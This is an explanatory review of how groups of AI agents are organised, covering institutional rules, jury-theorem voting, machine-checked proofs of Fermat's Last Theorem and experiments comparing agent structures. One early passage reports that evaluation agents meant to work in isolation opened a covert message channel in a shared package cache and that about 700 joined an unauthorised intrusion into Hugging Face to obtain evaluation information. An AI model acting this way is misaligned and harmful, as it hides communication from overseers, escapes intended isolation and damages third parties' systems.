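# Formal structures for AI agents that work and decide together: roles, procedures and human checks

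## What it means to organise AI agents formally

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. It might search a set of files, write a program, run it, read the error and try again. Several agents that work on a common task or decision form an agent group, whether they run on one model or several. Such groups now range from a handful of agents that vote on an answer to a population of about ten thousand that does research. A group needs some way to settle who does what, whose answer counts and who may stop whom. An institution is the set of explicit rules that settles this by defining who in the group may see, propose, decide, review and enforce what.

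The word *institution* comes from the social sciences, where it has a wider meaning. Polski and Ostrom, in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, apply it to any rule, norm or strategy that people generally know about and that gives them a reason to act in a particular way when a situation recurs. This includes both statutes and habits. They define an organisation as a set of such arrangements together with participants who share goals. The distinction is useful for AI agents because the same agents can work under different rules at different times. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, calls the design and study of such rules *institutional design* and argues that AI research has neglected it in favour of the individual agent.

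### Shared workspaces and institutions

Agents can share a folder, a message board or a pool of computing time without being organised. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) calls such a group a swarm, meaning agents in a shared environment with no institutions. It contrasts the swarm with the pipeline, which fixes a sequence of stages, and the planner, in which a supervising agent decides what every other agent does next. Pipelines and planners have explicit but simple rules.

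The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues identified the default conditions that hold in a human group when nobody has set any rules. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) lists them. There is only one position, which everyone occupies, and each participant can take any physically possible action and keep whatever it can obtain and defend. The same defaults hold in a swarm of AI agents without rules, where "physically possible" means whatever the agents' permissions allow. An agent with write access to the shared folder can overwrite another agent's results without breaking any rule.

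Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, represents an institution as four rules that govern who may observe and report what, which reports count as evidence, how that evidence updates a shared record, and in what form the record reaches whoever makes the final decision. Asking the same model more times does not create an institution, and neither does reformatting that leaves everyone's information and options unchanged. Han calls a penalty that nobody can connect to an observable violation "a declared norm, not an enforceable institution". An agent whose prompt names it "the critic" would hardly meet this demanding standard if it sees what every other agent sees and no one has to act on its objections.

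Swarms can organise themselves. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. The company intended them to work in isolation, but they found a covert channel in a shared cache of software packages and used it as a message board. According to Törnberg, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Asaria and colleagues report that within days one agent had become a key assigner of tasks, the work had split into separate streams, and the agents had mailboxes, veto conventions, recruiters and cryptographic signatures. About 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information about the evaluation.

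So these agents did have roles and procedures, even vetoes, but no person had chosen them. Asaria and colleagues assume that any large population of agents will acquire an organisation whether or not its designers provide one. A single incident is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and agents being tested together had an obvious reason to cooperate. But the incident does show that agents given no rules won't necessarily work independently. Törnberg warns designers who do write rules that informal conventions develop alongside the formal ones and can circumvent them.

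### Four questions and three levels of rules

Answering four questions shows the formal structure of an agent group. The first three draw on kinds of rule that Polski and Ostrom distinguish, using road traffic as one example.

1. Who holds which role? Position rules establish the roles, boundary rules govern how a participant enters or leaves one, and information rules govern what each participant can see. On the road there are drivers, pedestrians and officers, and a driver needs a licence.
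2. How does the group reach a decision? An aggregation rule turns several judgments or actions into one outcome. For agents this may be a majority vote, sometimes after an exchange of reasons.
3. Who can overrule whom? Authority rules fix what the holder of a position may do. Scope rules fix how far the outcome reaches and whether it is final: an officer may issue a citation, and a traffic court may hear an appeal against it.
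4. How do people check the result? Polski and Ostrom have no separate kind of rule for this, since people already fill the positions they study. Agents can produce more than anyone has time to read, so somebody has to decide which people look at what, and how they establish that the output is right and within the group's mandate.

Their list also includes payoff rules, which distribute costs and benefits. These matter most where agents compete for something scarce, such as computing time.

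Each of the four questions can arise at three levels. Operational rules govern day-to-day decisions. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules and how, and constitutional rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules. Polski and Ostrom illustrate this with American banks that wanted to open branches in other states. A bank could study the idea and hire lobbyists, but collective-choice rules gave the decision to legislatures. Federal law deferred to the states until Congress passed a new law in 1994. Congress could do this because the constitution lets it impose rules on the states, within limits, whereas no state may make rules for another.

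In an agent group, "every result needs two reviews" is an operational rule. A collective-choice rule sets who may raise that number to three, and a constitutional rule sets who appoints that person or agent. Törnberg uses these levels to give people authority over the group's purposes and the risks it may run, while agents choose their own methods without involving a person in every decision. In practice the levels are easy to mix up. For example, an agent that can edit the file containing its own instructions has collective-choice power, whether or not anyone meant to grant it.

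### Earlier models from computer science

Computer scientists were writing rules for groups of programs decades before language models. *ETHER* (Kornfeld, 1979) presented a programming language in which all the subgoals of a goal run in parallel, while processes called "opponents" try to show that a subgoal is unattainable. If an opponent succeeds, work on that subgoal stops. *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (Kornfeld and Hewitt, 1981) connected this style of computing to science and attributed the success of science to concurrency and pluralism, roughly many lines of work at once and room for rival approaches.

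The contract net is more specific about procedure. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposes a way for a network of processors to divide up work without a central controller, and tests it in a simulation of sensors that map vehicle traffic. A node with a task broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and the deadline. Sensor nodes rank the announcements by distance and bid to the nearest manager, giving their position and equipment. The manager awards contracts to a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Each side therefore chooses by its own criterion, the manager for coverage and the sensor for a short communication path.

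The four questions have short answers in Smith's protocol. The roles are manager and contractor, and a node is often both at once, since any contractor may split its task and announce the parts. The decision procedure is announcement, bid and award. Each task's manager has authority over it, monitors the work and processes the results. A human user takes part beforehand, by specifying how nodes rank tasks and bids. This human role was adequate when contractors returned sensor readings, but it is much less adequate when they return scientific claims.

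Electronic institutions build the rules into the environment. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, models them on human institutions such as the Spanish fish market, where buyers register before they bid and sellers deliver before the auction opens. The electronic version consists of "scenes", such as registration, auction and payment, with set routes between them. In each scene, a protocol specifies which messages each role may send, and agents can act only by sending messages. Designers do not need to know how an agent thinks, which suited open systems whose agents came from many developers. This also suits language models, whose reasoning is hard to predict from their instructions.

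### The jury theorem and what shared mistakes do to it

The classic argument for expecting several agents to decide better than one is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they judge independently, and each picks one of two options under majority rule. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority of an odd-sized group is correct rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

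With five agents, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. At $p = 0.7$ the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the group is right 83.7% of the time. Twenty-five such agents would be right about 98% of the time. If each agent is right less than half the time, the group does worse than any one of them alone. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time are right as a group only 31.7% of the time.

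Independence is the condition most at risk with AI agents. Suppose that all five agents copy a single judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the group is now right with probability 0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.837, or about 76.8%, so the copying halves the accuracy gained by voting.

Adding more agents helps very little. In half of all cases the agents copy a judgment that is wrong 30% of the time, so accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however large the group. Seven independent agents already reach 87.4%.

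Copying also changes what a given vote is worth. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the rule for independent voters: a majority that wins by a margin of $d$ votes is right with probability $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^d)$. Fourteen advisers at 70% are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. For the group of five, the same rule and the copying assumption give these figures:

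| Vote | Majority right, independent agents | Majority right, agents that copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 74.2% |
| All votes together | 83.7% | 76.8% |

A three-to-two majority is exactly as strong evidence as one agent's vote. The 74.2% entry is the chance that a unanimous panel is right when its agents sometimes copy each other. A four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one, because the dissenting vote proves that the agents did not copy this time.

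*Odds Law* (2026) states the general case. If any two voters' judgments have correlation $\gamma$, then $n$ of them behave like

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters, a number that never exceeds $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten. This effective number describes how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average, so one cannot read accuracy straight off it. The five part-time copiers have a correlation of 0.5 and an effective number of about 1.7, yet they still beat a single agent by almost seven points.

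Correlation between agents does not always limit a group's accuracy. In the same paper's analysis, the error that remains in a very large group equals the probability that a shared cause makes its members more likely to be wrong than right. If shared causes only make some cases harder, and each agent is still more likely to be right than wrong on every case, a large enough group will almost always reach the right answer by majority vote. Adding agents does not fix cases where most of the group is likely to be wrong together. This is a practical problem for models. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three nominally independent calls for a trading signal were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters.

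In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, which they trace to unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. They also see a tension between competence and independence. For example, if five agents all use the same excellent reference work, each will be right more often, but they will tend to be wrong together where the reference work is wrong.

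### How agents differ from human members

Members of a human committee also make correlated errors, because of shared schooling or a persuasive chair, but AI agents can make identical ones. Fifty copies of a model that misreads a certain kind of table will all tend to misread it, and giving them different names and job titles does not change the model that causes the error.

Rules that rely on lasting identities also work less well for AI agents. Törnberg points out that human institutions depend on reputation and reciprocity, whereas operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, or run it under changing identities. Banning an agent has little effect if its operator can start another a minute later, and if every agent gets one vote, an operator who runs a hundred agents gets a hundred votes. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable, backed by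 records of what each agent did and which model produced it. Recording the model also helps with voting, because it shows when several opinions came from the same model.

The same properties make agents easier to study and, in some respects, to manage. An operator can replace a reviewer that has seen its colleagues' verdicts with a fresh copy that hasn't, which no journal editor can do. Researchers can run matched populations on the same tasks, with the same models and resources, and change only the rule they want to test. Asaria and colleagues observe that no research funder can rerun a decade with a different proportion of risk-takers, while researchers can set that proportion in an agent population. Reruns are a limited check on answers, because a second run can catch a slip that the model makes one time in ten but will mostly repeat a mistake that it makes nearly every time.

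## One lead agent and 999 helpers: a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A computer can verify a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof step by step, which is a better check on agents than running them again. In 2026 two groups of agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first group, a few dozen agents, worked for 11 days on a platform designed for this kind of mathematics, while a researcher occasionally set priorities. The second group, one lead agent and 999 helpers, had only general-purpose tools and finished in 28.7 hours.

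Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, which is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work.

### What Lean checks

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check. Both groups used Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type, much as "integer" is a type in other languages, and a proof is code that has this type. A program called the kernel checks that the code has the right type. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps and cite older papers, but a Lean proof must supply everything that Lean's libraries lack. The libraries lacked most of the mathematics needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so people expected the job to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a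 five-year grant to do it by hand, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

An author can write *sorry* in place of a proof, and other proofs can still use the statement. This lets one agent rely on a lemma (an intermediate result) while another agent is trying to prove it. The finished work must not contain any *sorry*.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to. Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, in stable versions up to 4.33.1, that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem.

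### Eleven days with a shared graph

Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. That state is mostly a record of which statements the agents have proved, who is working on what, and which lemmas each unfinished proof still needs. If an agent keeps this record in its own working memory, it goes out of date whenever another agent finishes something. *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated work.

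Shared files make the problem worse. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that changing a lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and that agents editing the same files interfere with each other. Some large projects have a maintainer or a supervising agent merge every change, which creates a queue.

Their platform, also called Prove2Me, stores each statement separately from its proof and links the statements in a graph. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about high-dimensional cubes. An agent submits a "proof-sketch" that derives the theorem from three main lemmas and a small linking lemma, none of which needs a proof yet. Each unproved lemma becomes a task that any agent can take on without compiling the theorem above it. When the last lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting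 it, so later changes cannot break a finished proof-sketch. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which agents can search before writing a new statement.

On this platform, agents could look up what work was still open instead of having to remember it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day record of how the agents divided the work. They wrote statements, reviewed one another's statements, proved them and handed difficult steps to other agents. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sent short instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

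Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews helped but missed some errors. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer "had argued instead of computed". On day 9, the agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch above it by 12:54.

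The agents' estimates of difficulty were poor, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. One agent estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof needed a theorem that the project had rated at months. Another step, rated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form. A fixed schedule based on such estimates would soon have failed. The agents could change course when an estimate was wrong because a graph always showed them which statements were still open.

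The last open statement was marked "proved" late on 17 August. On the platform, this meant only that a statement's proof worked if the statements it relied on were true, so the team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project. The build confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker also accepted the proof.

### A thousand agents with ordinary tools

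The second run tested whether agents could do this without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line informal description. The agents also received the definitions that those statements use, one sentence on the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the first group had proved.

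The agents had little formal structure. One was the lead, told to split the problem into parts and assign them. The other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and to ask it if a task was unclear. Anthropic gave no other guidance on organisation. During the run, software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with some encouragement to continue.

With 999 helpers and 60 milestone statements, assigning one helper to each statement would have left most of the group idle. The lead, or the helpers themselves, had to break each statement into smaller pieces.

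Every agent worked in its own sandbox, a separate lightweight virtual machine with a copy of Lean and Mathlib. The team separated the agents because it had earlier run 100 of them on one shared machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate machines solved that problem but left the agents unable to see one another's work.

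The agents instead used a shared SQL database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Databases of this kind process changes as transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all, so a thousand agents can write at once without corrupting the record. If two helpers try to claim the same lemma, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. The database served the same purpose as the Prove2Me graph but had much less built in, so the agents had to decide for themselves what to write down.

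Each agent had its own branch, a private line of changes in the shared code repository, and could open a merge request to add its finished proofs to the main branch. A grader checked the proofs submitted there. The lead could decide who worked on what, but the grader did not consider its opinion of a proof. For safety, Anthropic isolated the agents and monitored their actions during and after the run.

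The helpers all ran the same model with the same tools, so the lead would have learned little from bids like those in Smith's contract net.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Output tokens (pieces of text written by the model) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
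| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me graph | SQL database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None |
| Main starting material | The goal statement, Mathlib and other published Lean projects | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence route, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |

The second group had a considerable head start. Forty-seven lemmas are few compared with 29,511 theorems, but the count is a poor guide to how much work they saved, because a single hard lemma can depend on thousands of others. The 59 milestones may have helped even more, because somebody had already found a workable way to divide the proof and state its parts correctly. The run therefore shows that a simple hierarchy can carry out a well-prepared project, but not that the same group could have prepared it.

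The two runs also cannot show that the hierarchy works better than the graph, because the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material changed along with the structure. Measuring the effect of the structure would require holding these other factors fixed, as in experiments on other tasks.

Using more agents did not reduce the total agent time. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours comes to 28,700 agent-hours, whereas even a hundred agents working for 11 days would come to only 26,400. The larger group had a head start and used at least as much agent time, but wrote a third as many tokens. Perhaps many helpers spent long periods waiting for tasks or for Lean to compile. The clear gain for Anthropic was getting a result in just over a day.

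Much smaller groups can also complete large formalisations. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for choosing under uncertainty, in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. Another team had earlier used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook in a week. The six agents had newer models and a different platform, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of the two.

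### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math used a similar approach on a much longer proof, that of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

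Here the agents were given an initial blueprint of 108 milestones, shown on the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors, a very different arrangement from one researcher sending occasional messages.

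The published literature was an imperfect plan for the proof. Most of the problems were small, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 explains that a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

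This case shows a weakness in dividing work along an existing proof. If a published step is false, no number of helpers can prove it, so someone has to notice that the plan is wrong and find another route. At Axiom, experts helped do this. In the first Fermat run, agents replaced false statements themselves, though on a smaller scale.

### Why one lead was enough

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to divide among helpers. Each helper needs the exact statement of its lemma and a list of what it may assume, and can ignore how others prove the rest. The formal statements contain everything that one part requires of another, so the lead has few disputes to settle. In most other joint work, the parts constrain each other in ways that nobody has written down.

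The order of work could still have limited the group. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports on FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University system that has formalised four theorems needed for the same classification. Its proof of one of them contains 30,298 declarations, and the longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. If agents proved everything from the bottom up, they would have to work through these levels in turn. With an average of about 66 declarations per level, a thousand agents would spend most of their time waiting. If someone writes the statements first, agents can work on many levels at once, and Anthropic's list of 60 gave the second group a start on this. But if a statement turns out to be false, the work built on it is wasted.

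FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. 韩 reports that this is 4.2 times faster than working without parallel tasks, a sign that some coordination overhead remains even in mathematics.

The automatic check does even more to keep the hierarchy simple, because it changes how many agents have to be right. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of proving a certain lemma. If 50 helpers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

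$$1-(1-0.05)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

With Lean, one valid proof is enough, and the agent that finds it doesn't have to persuade the other 49. A majority vote among agents that are so rarely right would almost always go wrong.

Copies of one model are not independent, and they may all miss the same idea. If they do, the group loses time, but everyone can see that the lemma is still unproved. In a vote, a shared mistake could pass for consensus. The machine check also limits the damage a bad lead can do. The lead may divide the work badly or waste hours of the helpers' time, but it cannot get an invalid proof accepted by approving it.

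Ordinary software has no equally complete check. Anthropic describes a programming project in which Claude began to break existing functions whenever it added new ones, so the engineer added automatic tests that blocked such changes. The tests worked on the same principle, but tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Even in mathematics, the agents did worst at things that Lean does not check. Anthropic published Claude's assessment of the first proof along with the timeline. Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The platform had kept the cards separate so that agents could work in parallel, and Lean accepts a correct lemma however many times it is repeated. The proof was valid, but in that form it would have failed most of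 Mathlib's mechanical entry rules.

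## The same agents under different structures: what comparisons show

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in groups, to isolate the effect of structure. They used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Compared with a single agent, the best structure raised the success rate by 81% on one benchmark, and the worst lowered it by 70% on another.

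### Four structures and a single agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent, which does everything in one loop and can look back at all its earlier steps, with four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them or counting votes.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent divides the task, sends the parts to helpers, then checks and combines what they return. The helpers do not write to each other.
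- **Decentralised:** there is no lead. Every agent can write to every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a lead directs the helpers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The independent groups had no aggregation rule, so their results do not test Condorcet's theorem or majority voting. The second Fermat run was mostly centralised and also had a shared database.

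The groups in the main comparison had at most four agents. All five arrangements had the same tools, prompts and limit on the total number of steps, so each member of a group could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

### Gains and losses by type of task

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change under two of the structures. On Finance-Agent, for example, a change of +81% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

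| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
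| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised groups did best at web search (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). No structure helped on PlanCraft, where the hybrid lost least (−39%). Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, the change was −0.3%. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench figures rest on only 20 tasks per configuration and are uncertain by about 20 percentage points each way, so single entries in those two rows are unreliable.

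Judging by the agents' logs, the finance and Minecraft results probably differed so much because agents can work on the parts of a company analysis at the same time. One agent read regulatory news, another searched official filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead combined their findings. A single agent made the same searches one after another and covered less.

To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised group assigned one agent to the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Each step also changes the conditions for the next, so the agents could not usefully work at the same time.

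Kim and colleagues also found that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most statistically robust result, and it makes sense, since a capable agent leaves fewer errors for other agents to fix. But PlanCraft combines a high single-agent success rate with steps that must happen in order, so either could explain why groups did much worse on it.

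### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, made from the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they do not count wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification factor on its own did not predict success in a statistical model that included the other measures of coordination.

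Still, the ranking of the structures is plausible. In an independent group nobody compares the outputs, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. In a centralised group, a lead reads all the reports and can notice disagreements or gaps. The clearest effect was on omissions, where an agent overlooks something already established. The omission rate was 16 to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent groups and 8% for centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid groups, against 1.8% in centralised ones.

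### What coordination costs

A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response. Independent groups needed 11.4, decentralised groups 26.1, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrids 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ for $n$ agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The exponent is above 1, so turns increase faster than the number of agents. The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It comes from small groups that mostly talked a lot, so it is not a sound basis for estimating turns in the Fermat run, where most of the thousand agents had no reason to write to each other.

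Even without any messages, the order of the work limits how much time a group can save. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction $p$ of a job can run in parallel, $n$ workers can finish it at most

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

times faster than one. With $p = 0.9$, five agents can be 3.6 times as fast and a thousand agents 9.9 times. With $p = 0.5$, even a thousand agents cannot quite double the speed.

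Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on earlier ones. Teams gained the most speed when most tasks were independent and almost none when 16 of the 20 depended on one another, as the law predicts. In the highly dependent sets, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

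In the same experiment, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned tasks in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when agents chose their own tasks and discussed who would do what. The self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, and started tasks before the ones they depended on were done. A database that rejects a second claim on a task, like the one in the Fermat run, prevents the most obvious of these collisions.

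This comparison makes assignment from above look better than it should, because the researchers divided the work themselves. A lead agent would have used time and tokens to do this, and might have divided it badly. Fixed assignments still had one measurable drawback. Agents waited longer for the slowest member, a median of 2.64 seconds per round compared with 1.42 without fixed assignments, because no agent could take over another's task.

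Several studies have looked for the best group size and found different answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one small model did best with seven agents. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that, among groups of 4 to 128 agents, performance on one synthetic task peaked at 16. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the optimum for building applications at about eight, the size at which each agent used the fewest tokens, but total token use kept growing with every agent added. The right size seems to depend on how many separate pieces the job has.

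### Settling early on one idea

Some problems are hard to divide because nobody knows which approach will work. On such problems, agents that share their thoughts can all follow the first plausible approach. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that a group adopts and then stays with. They compared three ways of organising agents that all ran GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a phased organisation solved 18 (78%).

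The phased organisation separates exploring from checking, which an ordinary team mixes. It first explores alternative approaches, so that the earliest idea does not take over, and then a team checks each promising answer. The order matters because checking encourages agents to concentrate on one candidate instead of looking for alternatives, and a group that does this too soon may perfect a solution that was never going to work.

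Keeping agents apart does not solve this problem when they are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their first code branch the same name. This similarity may partly explain why the independent agents did worst, and it suggests that somebody has to deliberately send the agents in different directions.

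With only 23 problems, each one is worth more than four percentage points. The step from 57% to 78% is five problems, which is a large difference, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely. The solve rate also doesn't show how much work each structure did, and exploring several approaches and checking each answer takes more work than pursuing one.

Zhou (2026), in *Maestro*, reports a similar gain in machine-checked mathematics. Many automatic provers split a difficult statement into lemmas, then split again any lemma they can't prove. If the original plan was wrong, they keep splitting until the budget runs out. In Maestro, agents report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can offer guidance, correct a false lemma, or discard and replan an entire branch. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems, while an ordinary coding agent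 running the same model proved 19.

In ProgramLab, another experiment by Lattimer and colleagues, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results, and it means a designer needs to know something about the work before choosing between the two.

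### Searching for flaws and writing shared code

Anthropic's study includes one task that divides easily and one that does not. In the first task, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. They coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned a particular section of code.

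With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, a third of the independent agents' 310,000, but the two searches did not cover the same code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search wherever it expected to find something. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories. For the core directories alone, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

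Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even though it ran longer and used four times as many tokens. Neither method came close to finding every flaw, so someone who wants as many as possible would do well to use both. The group also had an advantage that a count within the core leaves out. Its agents built their own tools, specialised in certain kinds of flaw and moved to places where flaws were easier to find, while independent agents with fixed assignments could not move.

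Agents writing a single program depend on each other's work more than agents searching separate files for flaws, because a change in one part of the program can break the rest. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. It tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for human players, and the interfaces were incomprehensible.

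The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 merge requests, but few of these changes reached the main version. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

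This does not show that hierarchy is useless for software, because the chief executive held its position only through a prompt, which is close to what Han calls a declared norm. A much better test of hierarchy would use a repository that accepts changes to a file only from the agent assigned to it.

### Which parts of a job to divide

Together, these experiments support adding agents where each can do its part without knowing how the others are doing theirs, and leaving work with one agent where each decision depends on the last. Financial research and the search for flaws are mostly the first kind of work, PlanCraft is the second, and the game falls somewhere in between.

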